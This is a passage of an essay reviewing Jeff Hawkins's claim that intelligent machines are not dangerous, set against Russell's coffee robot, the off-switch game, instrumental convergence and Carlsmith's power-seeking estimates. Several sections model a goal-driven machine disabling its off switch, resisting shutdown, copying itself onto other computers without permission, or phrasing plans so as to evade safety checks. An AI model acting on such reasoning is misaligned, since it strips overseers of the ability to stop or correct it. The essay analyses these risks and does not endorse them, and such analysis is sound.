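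The result also fails to hold for some machines that do have goals. Suppose the robot scores 1 for complying with its latest instruction, and switching it off counts as an instruction to stop. If it leaves the switch alone, it has a 0.9 chance of fetching the coffee and a 0.1 chance of being told to stop and stopping. Either outcome scores 1, so its expected score is 1. If it disables the switch and carries on regardless, its expected score is 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89, so it does better by letting people turn it off.

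If the goal is reworded slightly, to follow as many instructions as possible, the robot again has a reason to stay running, because it can't follow any more instructions once someone switches it off. Even with the better wording, a robot might raise its score by steering people towards easy instructions. Omohundro mentioned goals for which his argument fails, such as a machine's goal of turning itself off, but he called them perverse and irrelevant to most real systems. That seems too quick, since following the latest instruction is hardly a perverse goal for a machine. But such a goal does not come with intelligence, and builders have to choose it and word it carefully.

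### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy was to leave the machine unsure of its objective. In *Human Compatible* he blamed the usual way of building AI, in which people give a machine a objective to optimise. He wanted machines whose only purpose is to serve people's preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from people's choices.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, worked out when such a machine would let people switch it off. They disputed the view that an AI has no reason to resist unless somebody programs self-preservation into it, which is more or less what Hawkins believed. In their game, a robot considering an action can act immediately, bypassing the person in charge; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or tell the person what it intends to do and wait for her to allow it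 or switch the robot off. The robot is trying to do what is best for her, but it does not know how good the action would be for her.

Suppose the robot is about to book its owner a holiday that she cannot cancel. It estimates a 0.6 probability that she will love it, worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that she will hate it, worth −10.

- Booking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- If the robot asks first, and she blocks the holiday when she would hate it, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

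So the robot asks and leaves the off switch working. The difference of 4 is the expected loss she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

For the coffee robot, a person reaching for the switch was just an obstacle, like a power cut. Here the robot can learn from her decision whether its plan was good. If she instead pressed the switch at random, say 40 percent of the time regardless of the holiday's quality, asking would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better to book at once.

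The example therefore assumes that the owner knows whether she would like the holiday, and that she will block a bad one and allow a good one. It also assumes that she is there to answer, that the robot describes its plan well enough for her to judge it, and that waiting does little harm. The robot must believe all this too, since it acts on its beliefs.

Asking her is still worthwhile if she sometimes makes the wrong decision. If she does so 30 percent of the time, whether the holiday is good or bad, asking is worth 3, compared with 2 for booking without asking. At 40 percent the two options are equal, and beyond that the robot should ignore her. In this example, 40 percent is also how often the robot would be wrong if it booked without asking, so it defers to her only while it considers her judgement better than its own. A robot that is 95 percent sure she will love the holiday stops asking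 once it thinks she errs more than 5 percent of the time.

People would sometimes want a machine to keep its user from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the same reasoning applies to adults when a machine believes, correctly or not, that it knows better. As a robot learns more about its owner, it becomes surer of what she wants and has less reason to let her overrule it.

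Designers cannot avoid this by keeping the robot as uncertain as possible, because then it has no idea which holiday to suggest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait, but past a certain point makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. They also assumed that the robot can learn about the action only from the person at the switch. If it could learn another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

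*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original paper's simple mathematical models of the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes are typically unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. Even in this more general version, a robot that badly misjudges the person will still choose badly.

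### The premise under attack

Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell can accept most of what Hawkins said in 2004 about machines and human emotions. Bostrom even disliked Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an urge that a person feels and can sometimes resist through willpower. He remarked that nobody would normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns. They do it because not doing it would cause trouble and get in the way of other things they want.

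They reject the premise that a machine will have a lasting drive to stay running, gain resources or copy itself only if someone deliberately builds it in. The coffee robot's builder made it value coffee and gave it the ability to learn how the world works and choose between actions. These gave the robot a reason to disable the switch, although the builder never intended it.

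## 2014 to 2019: the public case against fear of AI

In *Is Research in Intelligence an Existential Risk?* (2014), Poggio quoted Elon Musk's remark that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and Stephen Hawking's warning on the BBC that it "could spell the end of the human race". Bill Gates voiced similar concern in an answer on Reddit in early 2015, according to Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015).

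### A talk and a forecast

Hawkins argued against fear of AI in December 2014 at iHuman, a Silicon Valley conference. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who also spoke there, reproduced a summary of the event from the trade magazine EE Times in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*. Hawkins thought that reverse engineering the neocortex was the fastest way to intelligent machines, since language and touch turned out to work on the same principles. "We're going to finish this off in less than five years, I believe," he said. According to the summary, he also assured the audience that AI is not inherently dangerous, but that the ability to self-replicate is.

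Jurvetson called it silly to think that evolution ends with humans, and suggested that people mainly dislike the idea of competing with something smarter in their own lifetimes. His reassurance does not fit well with Hawkins's, because Jurvetson was asking people to accept having successors, whereas Hawkins thought of intelligent machines as tools.

The five-year period in Hawkins's forecast ended in December 2019. By then he and his colleagues had a new theory of the neocortex, but it relied on certain cells being present in every column, which was still a hypothesis. This was his second forecast of this kind to fail. In 2004 he had expected researchers to find the cortex's procedure within five or ten years. According to Chace's *A new theory of intelligence*, by 2021 he expected machines with human-level intelligence in two or three decades. He did not believe that deep learning, the training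 of large artificial neural networks, would produce them unless the networks modelled the world as a brain does. In *AI Isn’t Intelligent*, a later episode of the podcast Life With Machines, he still argued that true intelligence would come only after somebody had discovered how the brain works.

Deep learning nevertheless produced language models, the most capable general AI systems so far, without anyone first reverse engineering the neocortex. So Hawkins was wrong about the fastest route to intelligent machines, unless one accepts his view that language models are not intelligent.

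Hawkins could still be right about drives, but the disagreement over timing is a little odd. Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that he and Bostrom expected human-level machines later than AI scientists typically did. They wanted safety research to start early because they thought it would take decades. Hawkins, who was more optimistic about safety, expected to finish the main scientific work in five years. On that schedule, people would have had very little time to find out whether he was right about safety.

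### The case Hawkins made

In March 2015 Hawkins made his case in an essay on the technology news site Recode, "The Terminator Is Not Coming. The Future Will Thank Us." Muehlhauser replied that year, and collected this and his many other replies to people who thought the risk overblown in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015). He labelled each reply with the points in dispute, which for Hawkins were self-replication, anthropomorphic AI, intelligence explosion and timelines. LeCun and several others got the label "malevolence confusion", but only Hawkins got self-replication, so that part of the argument seems to have been distinctively his.

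Taken together with what he had said in 2004 and 2008, the 2014 talk gives this argument:

1. Everything people count as intelligence comes from one learning procedure in the neocortex, so engineers can copy that procedure by itself.
2. Fear, ambition and desire come from the old brain, and a machine without an old brain will lack them unless someone adds them.
3. Self-replication is dangerous, but it is a separate ability that an intelligent machine need not have.
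4. A new machine needs training, which takes time, so machines cannot become vastly more intelligent overnight.
5. Therefore intelligent machines are not dangerous in themselves.

Hawkins can get from the first four statements to the fifth only if human-like drives, replication and sudden growth are the only things that could make an intelligent machine dangerous. Russell's coffee robot is a counterexample. It feels no fear and doesn't copy itself or get smarter, yet it has a reason to disable its off switch.

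Hawkins returned to the subject in June 2016, when he and Dubinsky gave a podcast interview to Recode's co-founder Kara Swisher. According to Recode's *Donna Dubinsky and Jeff Hawkins, co-founders, Numenta* (2016), they said that one learning algorithm underlies everything from language to art to engineering, and that they hoped to teach it to a machine. They also argued that nobody should fear machines taking over the world.

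In the interview, Hawkins also extended his view of the old brain from machines to people. Christy describes the exchange in *Jeff and Donna on Recode Decode Podcast*, a note on Numenta's forum. Swisher asked whether the human brain was getting better and suggested that that year's events pointed the other way. Hawkins responded by asking how humanity could embrace more of the new brain (the intellect) and shed more of the old brain (the emotions).

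In Hawkins's division of the brain, the old brain makes a crocodile look after its young, and in people it presumably contributes a good deal to pity and affection. A machine without an old brain would therefore lack kindness as well as hatred. It wouldn't wish anyone harm, so someone who blames the old brain for human conflict would understandably expect it to be safe. But it also wouldn't hold back when its work was hurting someone, unless its builders had given it a reason to.

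### Replication without intelligence, and intelligence without replication

Hawkins is right that intelligence and replication are conceptually separate. A cold virus has no brain or world model, but it makes huge numbers of copies of itself inside its host. A mule can learn its way around a farm but almost never breeds. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that a machine will replicate simply because it is intelligent.

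He also had good reasons to single out replication as dangerous. Something that doubles every hour turns into nearly 17 million things in a day. A misbehaving replicator is harder to stop than a single machine because its owner has to find and switch off every copy. Replication can also produce drives. If the copies differ slightly, the ones that are better at surviving and spreading become more common, which is how animals came to have drives.

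The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel made a related argument in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He agreed that self-interest has nothing to do with intelligence, and pointed out that some viruses do terrible things. But he thought machines could become self-interested if they had to compete for resources such as electricity and could alter their own behaviour. He added that this would take time and that people would have to start the process.

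But people could start a competition for survival among machines without meaning to. Suppose a company runs a thousand trading programs that adjust themselves, and each month it pays for electricity to run only the ones that earned the most. The company wants profit, but it has also set up such a competition. A program that looks more profitable than it is, or that avoids the monthly review, will outlast one that reports its earnings accurately.

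### When the clever machine is a file

An animal's intelligence gives it very little help with the mechanics of reproduction. However clever people are, they cannot think a second adult into existence with the same memories and skills. For software that runs on ordinary computers, making a copy is a practical task with a few steps:

- get access to the files that hold the program and everything it has learned;
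- find another computer that can run them, and get permission to use it or find a way around the lack of permission;
- transfer the files and start the program;
- keep the copy running, which may mean paying for it.

Companies give these jobs to computer administrators, whom they hire partly for their intelligence. A machine that can do an administrator's work therefore has most of the skills it needs to copy itself, even if nobody set out to build a replicator. Hawkins and Dubinsky themselves say that the cortical algorithm can learn engineering, and this work is fairly simple engineering.

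The size of the files would not be much of an obstacle. Hawkins and Blakeslee estimated in 2004 that a machine version of the human cortex would need 8 trillion bytes of memory. Transferring that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take just under eighteen hours.

Other obstacles are more serious. If the machine runs on special chips and nobody has a spare set, a copy can't run anywhere, and making new chips takes factories, rare materials and thousands of people. Hawkins has a strong case if he means that intelligent machines will not build more machines from scratch any time soon. Owners can also make copying difficult by limiting the machine's outgoing connection. At one megabit per second, the same transfer takes about two years.

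But such limits come from how people build and guard a machine, and owners have to keep them in place. Hawkins's own plan to copy one machine's training into many others would remove one of them, because it requires many machines able to hold a copy. When Hawkins says that an intelligent machine need not replicate, he is right, but for software this may mean only that nobody has given it access to its own files, or that it has no reason to copy them. (Tests since 2023 have examined whether language models can carry out the steps.)

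### A reason to make a copy

Animals reproduce because of drives that evolution gave them. A machine could have a much more ordinary reason. Suppose someone gives Hawkins's weather machine a job in addition to its world model, and tells it to make sure that storm warnings go out all year. With invented numbers, say that its computer has a 0.1 chance of failing during the year, that computers in different cities fail independently, and that running each extra copy costs the equivalent of 0.02. If the machine assigns a value of 1 to a year of uninterrupted warnings and 0 to anything less, its options are worth:

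- 0.9 with no copies;
- 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 with one copy, because both computers fail with a probability of only 0.01;
- 0.999 − 0.04 = 0.959 with two copies.

So the machine does best if it makes exactly one backup. Doing so no more reflects an urge to reproduce than a bank's keeping a second set of its records in another city does.

The example also shows that a goal can give a machine a reason to copy itself a limited number of times. Each extra backup makes less difference, and here the second is not worth its cost. If the machine's job is instead to do as much of something as it can, such as testing possible medicines, each copy may add about as much work as the one before. The machine then has a reason to keep copying itself until it runs out of computers or they become too expensive.

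The weather machine can also lose its reason to copy itself. If its owners already keep a backup, it gains little by making another. If it expects them to shut it down for making unauthorised copies, it may do better to ask permission. But whether a machine has a reason to replicate depends on its job and circumstances, so Hawkins cannot rule out such a reason just because the machine lacks an old brain.

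### The reply that nobody assumed malice

Hawkins directed much of his argument at people who expect machines to resent or hate their makers, an expectation that films encourage. But in a World Economic Forum article published the same month as Hawkins's talk, Muehlhauser treated this expectation as a misunderstanding of the case for risk. He wrote that a human-level machine probably would not "wake up" or be malicious. He thought those scenarios "anthropomorphize AI systems too much", which is almost exactly Hawkins's complaint.

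Muehlhauser worried that a machine might wipe out humanity as a side effect of using all available resources to pursue its goals, such as making paperclips, winning an election or detecting terrorists. He drew on Russell's argument that a machine would try to survive and acquire resources in order to complete its task. He also drew on Russell's point that human values are very hard to pin down, so the machine's goals may not match them.

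Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and co-founded OpenAI later that year, made much the same argument in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015). He compared the machine to people washing their hands, who wish the bacteria no ill but don't want bacteria getting in the way of human plans. Altman thought such indifference more likely than malice, because most goals could use resources that humans are using now.

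Altman's comparison with bacteria works well for motives, but it assumes the machine is powerful. People can wash bacteria off because the bacteria cannot stop them, and Altman would have to argue separately that people could not stop a machine. Muehlhauser was more careful, and said outright that his points did not establish a serious threat to humanity, because the technical problems might look less daunting after a few decades of research, or countries might solve the problem together, as they did with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

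He also reported a survey of the world's most cited AI scientists. On average, they gave a 40 percent probability to an outcome that was "on balance good" and 8 percent to an existential catastrophe. Like Hawkins, they considered a catastrophe unlikely on average. But if Hawkins's argument worked, the probability would be close to zero for machines that nobody had enabled to replicate, and 8 percent is well above that.

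Muehlhauser's reply depends on the prediction that human-level machines would make plans and carry them out on their own, unlike the simple AI systems of 2014. A machine that only models the world would make no such plans, but people also wanted other kinds of machines. Omohundro (2015) observed in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics* that people were already using AI routinely to control robots and manage risk, and that large companies had just invested billions of dollars in the technology.

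### Zador and LeCun's argument from evolution

In September 2019 Zador and LeCun reached a conclusion close to Hawkins's by different reasoning, in the Scientific American article *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They argued that intelligence, like horns or sharp claws, is an adaptation that evolved because it helped animals survive and reproduce. Those goals were already present as instincts in the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

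Zador and LeCun thought people mistakenly link intelligence with the drive to dominate because humans descend from often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain dominance. If humans had descended from elephants or orangutans, they might see less of a connection. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over females. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. From these and other observations, Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. They added that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

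They thought people would almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and they worried about lost jobs and growing inequality. But even in the worst case, they wrote, the robots "will remain under our command".

Zador and LeCun's argument improves on Hawkins's in scope, since it applies to any AI that people build without natural selection. Hawkins's argument depended on building a machine that copies the neocortex and leaves out the old brain, so it had little bearing on other designs. The animal examples are also decent evidence against the idea that intelligence automatically brings a wish to dominate.

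Animals got a survival instinct through evolution, but a machine that never evolved could still have a reason to survive, because evolution is only one possible source of self-preservation. Hawkins could say that his machine would have a world model and no goal, but Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to gain and use knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal". Omohundro and Russell needed only a goal to argue that a machine would have a reason to preserve itself.

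Two of their own examples also fit Russell's argument. They mention Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, as the sort of goal people could give a machine. A robot that is switched off cannot protect anybody, so one that follows this law has a reason to resist being switched off whenever it expects people to get hurt while it is off. They also describe HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as turning on its crew to preserve itself. In the film, HAL knows that the astronauts plan to disconnect it, and tells one of them that the mission is too important for it to let him jeopardise it, which is much closer to Russell's argument than to a survival instinct.

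### Russell's reply

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, where Russell, Zador and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio joined the discussion. Russell answered with the coffee robot and its button for switching off the human, this time as a Markov decision process. This is a standard mathematical model of decision-making that specifies the situations an agent can be in, the actions available in each, the probability of each result and the reward for it. In Russell's version the only reward is for fetching the coffee, and the best solution is to press the button. According to Parlons Futur, a French site that reproduces part of the exchange, Russell stressed that the robot has no hatred, no built-in emotions and "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

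This is an effective answer to the argument from evolution because the best action in the model doesn't depend on how the robot came to exist. Russell said that nobody could rebut the point, since it was a simple mathematical observation. He was right about the model, at least as long as pressing the button carries no penalty for the robot. But it doesn't follow that the machines people build will resemble the model. They may have other goals that count against pressing the button, have no such button, or fail to find the best solution.

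In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun also argued that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable because it needs hardware and power. A virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. He added that a second machine, built solely to neutralise the dangerous one, would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

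The point about vulnerability is reasonable for a machine in one building. It is much weaker for software that has copied itself to computers in many countries, so it depends on whether the machine can replicate, a question Hawkins had raised. The guard machine would help only if people built it in time and it could recognise what it was meant to stop. It would also have a goal of its own, which would give it the same kind of reason as the coffee robot to keep itself running.

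The debate seems to have changed few minds. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* often agrees with Russell and Bengio and thinks LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, but finds the whole discussion confused. It argues that both sides should have debated how likely it is that gaining power is the best way for a machine to achieve its goal. Russell had shown with an example that it can be. LeCun and Zador could have accepted the example and asked how many real goals and situations are like it, but nobody in the debate worked that out.

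## 2021: "A Thousand Brains" and the claim that a map has no motivations

In 2004 Hawkins had answered people who expected machines to resent their makers. By the time he wrote *A Thousand Brains*, he also had to answer the worry that a machine might pursue a goal people had given it and prevent them from stopping it. He calls this goal misalignment, and he bases his answer on a comparison between the neocortex and a map.

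### What a map leaves out

Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map. A ruthless general could use a map to plan how to surround and kill an opposing army, and a trader could use the same map to exchange goods peacefully. Some maps suit war better than trade, but the wish to fight or trade comes from the person holding the map. Likewise, he thinks the neocortex learns a model of the world that has no goals or values, and the old brain supplies the purpose. The model helps a person act more skilfully, whether their old brain is aggressive or benevolent.

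The analogy is right about knowledge. Two generals can agree on every fact about a town and disagree about whether to bomb it.

But in Hawkins's theory, the brain uses its reference frames to plan and to move as well as to predict, and a paper map doesn't plan anything. That makes the neocortex more like a car's navigation system, which works out a route once somebody enters a destination. Suppose such a system guides a robot, and its map of an office includes the coffee machine, the robot's off switch and the people who might press it. With no destination, the switch is just another object in the office. Once somebody enters "coffee", the system looks for the route most likely to get there, and the best one may include disabling the switch.

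### Food, a river and some tigers

Hawkins explains how goals guide a brain by imagining a conversation between its two parts, the old brain and the neocortex. The old brain says it is hungry and wants food. The neocortex reports that two places nearby had food in the past. One route follows a river, and the other crosses an open field where some tigers live. The neocortex reports this calmly, without preferring either route. But the old brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases chemicals that raise the heart rate and cause the other changes people feel as fear. It may also release chemicals called neuromodulators into broad areas of the neocortex, which in effect tell the neocortex to drop the idea.

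In this exchange, the neocortex knows where the tigers are and the old brain cares about them. Hawkins concludes that an animal without an old brain would not object to the tigers. That is true of an animal with no drives, but one that has hunger and no fear can still have a reason to avoid them. Suppose food is worth 1 to it and no food is worth 0, both places certainly have food, and tigers kill three in ten of the animals that cross the field. The river route is then worth 1 and the field route 0.7. If the animal can plan and knows that being killed would stop it from eating, it will take the river route without being afraid.

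So a drive for food and a good world model are enough to produce caution about tigers. Hawkins could reply that the hunger still had to come from somewhere. He would be right, but he also thinks a useful machine needs something that serves the same function as hunger.

### Goals for robots on Mars

In the tenth chapter, Hawkins writes, "Intelligent machines also need goals and motivations." He imagines sending a team of robots to Mars to build a habitat for people, only to find the robots lying in the sunlight all day charging their batteries.

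Hawkins says an intelligent machine needs a body with sensors that can move, an equivalent of the neocortex, and a stand-in for parts of the old brain. The body may be virtual, like a program that explores the internet by following links. The stand-in for the old brain has to provide basic movements, safety behaviours and goals. For example, a drone that delivers emergency supplies after a disaster should have stable flight and landing built in, so that its intelligent part can work out which areas need help most. Engineers would also have to design the machinery for goals. The goals could be fixed, like the desire to eat, or learned, like people's ideas of a successful life.

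This differs considerably from the argument of 2004, when Hawkins described a machine with senses and a cortex-like memory and thought it safe because its builders had left out everything else an animal has. In 2021 he has them add some of it, and claims only that goals do not come with intelligence and will not appear on their own. Omohundro and Bostrom could accept that, since they began with a machine that already had a goal and asked what else it would have reason to do. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who shares much of Hawkins's view of the brain, objected the same year that giving the machine a job makes it dangerous again.

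Hawkins wants any goals to rest on safety measures such as Asimov's first two laws, which require a robot not to harm people and to obey them. He leaves out the third, which requires it to protect itself. This omission seems sensible, but the first law alone can give a robot a reason to stay switched on, as it did in Zador and LeCun's example. The robot could still refuse an order to shut down, because Asimov ranked obedience below preventing harm.

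### Unplugging a conscious machine

The ninth chapter begins with a panel discussion at which a Yale philosophy professor said that people would probably have a moral obligation not to turn off a conscious machine. Hawkins disagreed, although he has no doubt that machines built on the brain's principles will be conscious. He thinks awareness depends on being able to remember and replay one's recent thoughts and experiences. Suppose a man washes his car, and at dinnertime somebody resets his brain to the state it was in that morning. He will deny washing the car, and when he sees a video of himself doing it, he may insist that he was not conscious at the time. Hawkins believes that a machine able to store and replay the states of its world model would be conscious in the way the man was.

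Hawkins wrote, "I would have no concerns about unplugging a conscious machine." He argued that people turn off every night when they go to sleep and turn on again when they wake, and he sees no difference between that and unplugging a machine and plugging it in later.

Hawkins argues that fear of death and sorrow for the dead come from the old brain, so machines will be indifferent to being turned off for good, taken apart or thrown away unless people deliberately build in something equivalent. If people did give machines such emotions, he would take a different position. He would also consider the feelings of anyone who had become attached to the machine. The biologist Richard Dawkins, who praised the book warmly in its foreword, suspected that this part of it might be controversial.

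Hawkins's argument concerns what a machine would feel. If emotions do come only from the old brain, he has good grounds for saying that a machine without one would not dread being scrapped. What the machine would do is a separate matter. A surgeon halfway through an operation isn't afraid of sleep and may be longing for it, but she will not lie down until she has finished. She has a job, and she can't do it asleep. In the same way, a Mars robot could be indifferent to its own existence and still have a reason to keep people from switching it off before the habitat is ready. (Since 2023, researchers testing language models have looked at whether they act to prevent a shutdown, which does not depend on whether they mind it.)

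### The broom that would not stop

Hawkins illustrates goal misalignment with Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then doesn't know how to stop it. He chops it up with an axe, and gets more brooms and more water. In the modern version, people ask a machine to make as many paper clips as possible, and it turns all the Earth's resources into paper clips. Hawkins thinks that a disaster of this kind depends on two improbabilities:

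- **The machine stops listening.** It accepts the first request but ignores later ones.
- **People cannot stop it.** It can command enough resources to defeat every human attempt to do so.

Hawkins asks why anyone would design a machine that stops accepting new instructions. He compares this to a self-driving car that takes a destination and then ignores every request to stop or go somewhere else. The car would also have to lock its doors and disconnect the steering wheel, the brake pedal and the power button.

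No sensible engineer would deliberately build a machine that resists new instructions, but a machine can have a reason to resist them without anyone intending it, as Russell's coffee robot had a reason to disable its switch. Today's self-driving cars do not have this problem because they plan a path along the road, not a way of dealing with a passenger who might change the destination. Hawkins wants machines with much broader world models, which would cover passengers too. Engineers could make such a machine score well for following the latest instruction, as in the version of the coffee errand where the robot leaves its switch alone. But Hawkins assumes that machines will keep following new instructions unless somebody deliberately prevents it.

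Hawkins uses his own car as an example of a machine with a safety feature that ignores his requests. The car normally responds to the pedals, but if it detects an obstacle he is about to hit, it overrides him and brakes. He expects engineers to build similar protections into intelligent machines.

Automatic braking is a good model for dangers that a simple device can recognise. The system needs little more than the distance to an obstacle and the speed of approach, and no other part of the car works to get around the brakes. A device that stops a machine when its plan would ruin somebody's business or mislead the people in charge is much harder to specify. If the machine has a reason to carry out that plan, it may also have a reason to describe it in a way that doesn't trigger the device.

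Hawkins's case against an unstoppable machine is stronger. Such a machine would need control of most of the world's communications, production and transportation, which a rogue car could never get. The one shortcut he can think of is blackmail. A machine in charge of nuclear weapons could threaten to use them if anyone tried to stop it, and one that controlled most of the internet could threaten to disrupt communications and commerce. Societies already guard against people doing this, for instance by requiring several people to launch a missile. Hawkins concludes that no machine can take over the world's resources "unless we let it".

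The precautions he describes are real, but they work best against a single machine that acts openly. If the people who could stop a machine don't know that they should, it doesn't need to defeat them. Hawkins also expects owners to train one robot and then copy its learned connections into many others. If the original learned something dangerous, all of the copies have it too, even if they belong to a thousand companies and no single machine controls much.

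Hawkins treats the two improbabilities as independent, which makes the disaster look less likely than it may be. If each has a probability of 0.1 and they are independent, the chance of both is 0.01. But a machine with a reason to avoid being stopped also has a reason to gather the resources that would make it hard to stop. If the first therefore raises the chance of the second to 0.5, the chance of both is 0.05, five times as high.

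Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, handled this more carefully. He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. One premise was that machines with the wrong objectives would seek power over people in ways that did great damage. The next, to which he gave 40 percent, was that the problem would grow until humanity had lost control altogether. Multiplying the six probabilities gave about 5 percent for a catastrophe of this kind by 2070, and he raised that estimate to more than 10 percent the following year. Carlsmith also thought the disaster improbable, then, but much too likely to ignore.

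These figures are personal judgements, and doubting one premise can lower the total a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence*, by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, likewise treats whether AI systems would seek power and whether they could obtain it as separate steps in the argument, and Hawkins was right to ask for both.

### Disease, conquest and factories

People who disagree with Hawkins often remind him of the indigenous peoples who felt secure until foreigners arrived with better weapons. He grants some truth in this, but says that the invaders' greed and desire for fame and dominance caused the destruction, and that their technology only helped. He adds that introduced diseases killed far more indigenous people than the invaders did directly. The bacteria and viruses responsible had what he calls "a drive to multiply" but no technology or intelligence.

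Hawkins uses this to rank the dangers of three things that people tend to confuse. He considers self-replication the most dangerous, motivations second and intelligence the most benign. He thinks someone who wanted to kill everybody would do better to engineer a virus than to build an intelligent machine. He also argues that motivations come from evolution, so a machine that is not replicating or evolving will not suddenly develop a wish to enslave anyone.

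The diseases support Hawkins's point about replication, but they also count against the idea that a thing is safe if it has no greed or hatred, because a virus has neither. People also needed intelligence to build and navigate the ships that carried the diseases across the ocean.

Hawkins thinks intelligent machines will not want to replicate, or be able to, unless people go to great lengths to bring this about. In August 2021 he discussed this with the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman in *Jeff Hawkins: The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence*. Fridman thought companies might find it profitable to automate the factories that make robots. Hawkins answered that a factory is not really replicating itself if people have to help. It would have to mine its own materials, get its own energy and run the whole supply chain, and he said nobody would manage this in the next hundred years.

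That definition is too strict to include his own favourite example, the virus, which needs a living cell's machinery to copy itself. Software that copied itself onto rented computers would likewise depend on factories and power stations that people run, so a ban on self-replicating factories would not prevent it.

### The argument with Harris about intuition

Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster with a doctorate in neuroscience, had interviewed Hawkins a few weeks before Fridman did. Their interview, *The Future of Intelligence*, was released on 9 July 2021 and covered AI risk, the alignment problem and the difference between a bad outcome and an existential one. By Hawkins's account, Harris at one point appealed to his intuition about the danger, and Hawkins stopped him because he thought the word "intuition" explained their whole disagreement. Hawkins told Fridman that he was not using intuition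 himself, and that he understood what he was building well enough to know what it would do. He thought that people who lacked this understanding imagined something like a human or an animal instead.

In a 2016 TED talk, "Can we build AI without losing control over it?", Harris had explained a worry that did not depend on machines having animal drives. He said electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of good researchers would do about 20,000 years of their intellectual work in a week. He asked how people could understand, let alone constrain, a mind that progressed at that rate.

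Hawkins had already argued in 2008 that training takes time, and *A Thousand Brains* adds examples of work that faster thinking would barely speed up. To find out how common planets are around other stars, astronomers had to build a new kind of telescope and collect data for years. Training laboratory rats takes just as long no matter who is studying them. He expects his Mars robots to finish the habitat perhaps only several times sooner than people would, because heavy materials bend and break if they are moved too fast.

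He makes exceptions for some mathematics and for a machine that explores the internet, which could learn as fast as it could open files. These exceptions matter more than he allows, because finding a weakness in a computer system or copying a program to another computer is more like exploring the internet than training rats. He also argues that no machine could be better than people at everything, because there is too much to know and it keeps changing. That is probably true of a single machine, but a machine could be hard to stop without being better than people at everything.

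On whether people could follow what a machine was doing, Hawkins says he can understand Einstein's discoveries even though he could never have made them. That is encouraging about any single discovery, but less so about Harris's machine, because people would have to check its work at their own speed, and it would do much more while they were checking one week's work.

### What Hawkins told Fridman

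Fridman doubted that knowing how a system works is enough to predict its effects. Engineers understood Twitter's early recommendation algorithms, he said, but not how those algorithms would change societies once millions of people used them. Hawkins replied that something nobody can predict is different from something that cannot happen. The inventors of the computer could not foresee what people would use it for, including making viruses. But no program can make a computer add a register, one of the small memory units inside its processor, to its own hardware. He thought a machine inventing its own goals was impossible in the same way.

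This distinction is useful, and it holds for final goals. If the design has no mechanism for producing new ones, the machine will not, to take Hawkins's example, wake up one morning tired of driving. But it could plan to disable a switch without any new part, using only a goal that somebody supplied and knowledge that it was built to learn. Such a plan, like a computer virus, is possible on a well-understood machine even if the machine's inventor did not foresee it. Hawkins also had not finished building the machine he was describing, so he could not yet check whether its behaviour justified his confidence.

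Fridman also suggested that a machine without a sense of mortality might be too lazy to get things done. Hawkins agreed that a neocortex without some motivation could be called useless, but said that understanding the world would never by itself make a machine care about living. He said the desire to live is built into animals, not learned. When Fridman argued that a self-driving car in Manhattan needs a deep grasp of human nature to deal with pedestrians who step out and look away, Hawkins replied that a machine could learn this, just as a person can study apes without becoming one.

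Hawkins accepted that an intelligent machine would sometimes ignore commands, since his car already did. He denied that it would do so because it had developed its own goals and did not care about people's purposes. This position is more careful than the one in the book, where he treats ignoring later requests as improbable in itself. It also means that people will have to distinguish a machine that overrides them for their safety from one that overrides them for some other reason, though the two may look the same to a driver.

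### Harm from machines that obey

Hawkins told Fridman that AI was "a dangerous technology" and that he was "totally worried about it". In the book he describes autonomous weapons that armies could deploy by the tens of thousands, and machines that governments could use for propaganda and political control. He wants enforceable international agreements like those on chemical weapons. But he denies that machines will threaten human existence of their own accord, and he thinks a bad person using them would probably not exterminate humanity either.

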